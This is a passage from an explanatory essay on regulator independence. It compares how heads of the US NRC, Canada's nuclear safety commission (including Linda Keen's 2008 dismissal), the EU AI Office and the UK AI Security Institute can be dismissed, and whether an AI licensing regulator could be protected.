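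Much of this work began earlier. Congress ordered Part 53 in 2019, TerraPower applied for its permit in March 2024, and the NRC says its changes build on the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance and wants more reactors built, told Camacho that the agency had already been getting faster before the White House intervened. Presidential control has also slowed some work. The commissioners were ready to publish the draft fusion rule in May 2025, but it did not leave White House review until February 2026.

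The order may well have sped up the agency, since firm deadlines usually speed up work. But Congress and the president can both set deadlines without dismissing anyone. A list of licences is also little evidence of safety, because a weakness that reviewers missed may not show for years.

The accountability argument also holds only if voters can see what the president did. If the White House weakens a draft rule in private, voters see only the version both offices agreed on and may blame the NRC.

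### Dismissal rules in Canada, the EU and Britain

Under Canadian law, members of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission serve terms of up to five years, and the government can remove them only for cause. In November 2007 the commission found that an old reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, had been running without emergency power connected to two of its cooling pumps. The reactor made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, and hospitals ran short while it was shut. In December, Parliament passed an emergency law to restart it.

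In January 2008, the Canadian government dismissed Linda Keen as president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission after a safety decision it disliked. She stayed on as an ordinary member until she resigned later that year. A court upheld the dismissal in 2009 because her legal protection covered her membership of the commission but not the presidency.

The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute have no comparable protection. The head of the AI Office is a Commission official and can be moved to another post by the Commission, which also makes the final decisions on fines and restrictions. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French minister cannot lawfully order them to spare a French developer, but the treaties don't protect the office from the Commission itself.

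The British institute's staff are civil servants with ordinary employment rights, which protect their jobs but not the institute's remit. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on security risks, which required no new law.

Both the EU and Britain could protect the heads of an AI regulator from dismissal. EU law already protects members of national data protection authorities, who can be dismissed early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In the United States, members of an AI commission with the power to license could not have this protection, because of a constitutional ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials. The ruling would apply equally to a commission that regulated only reactors.
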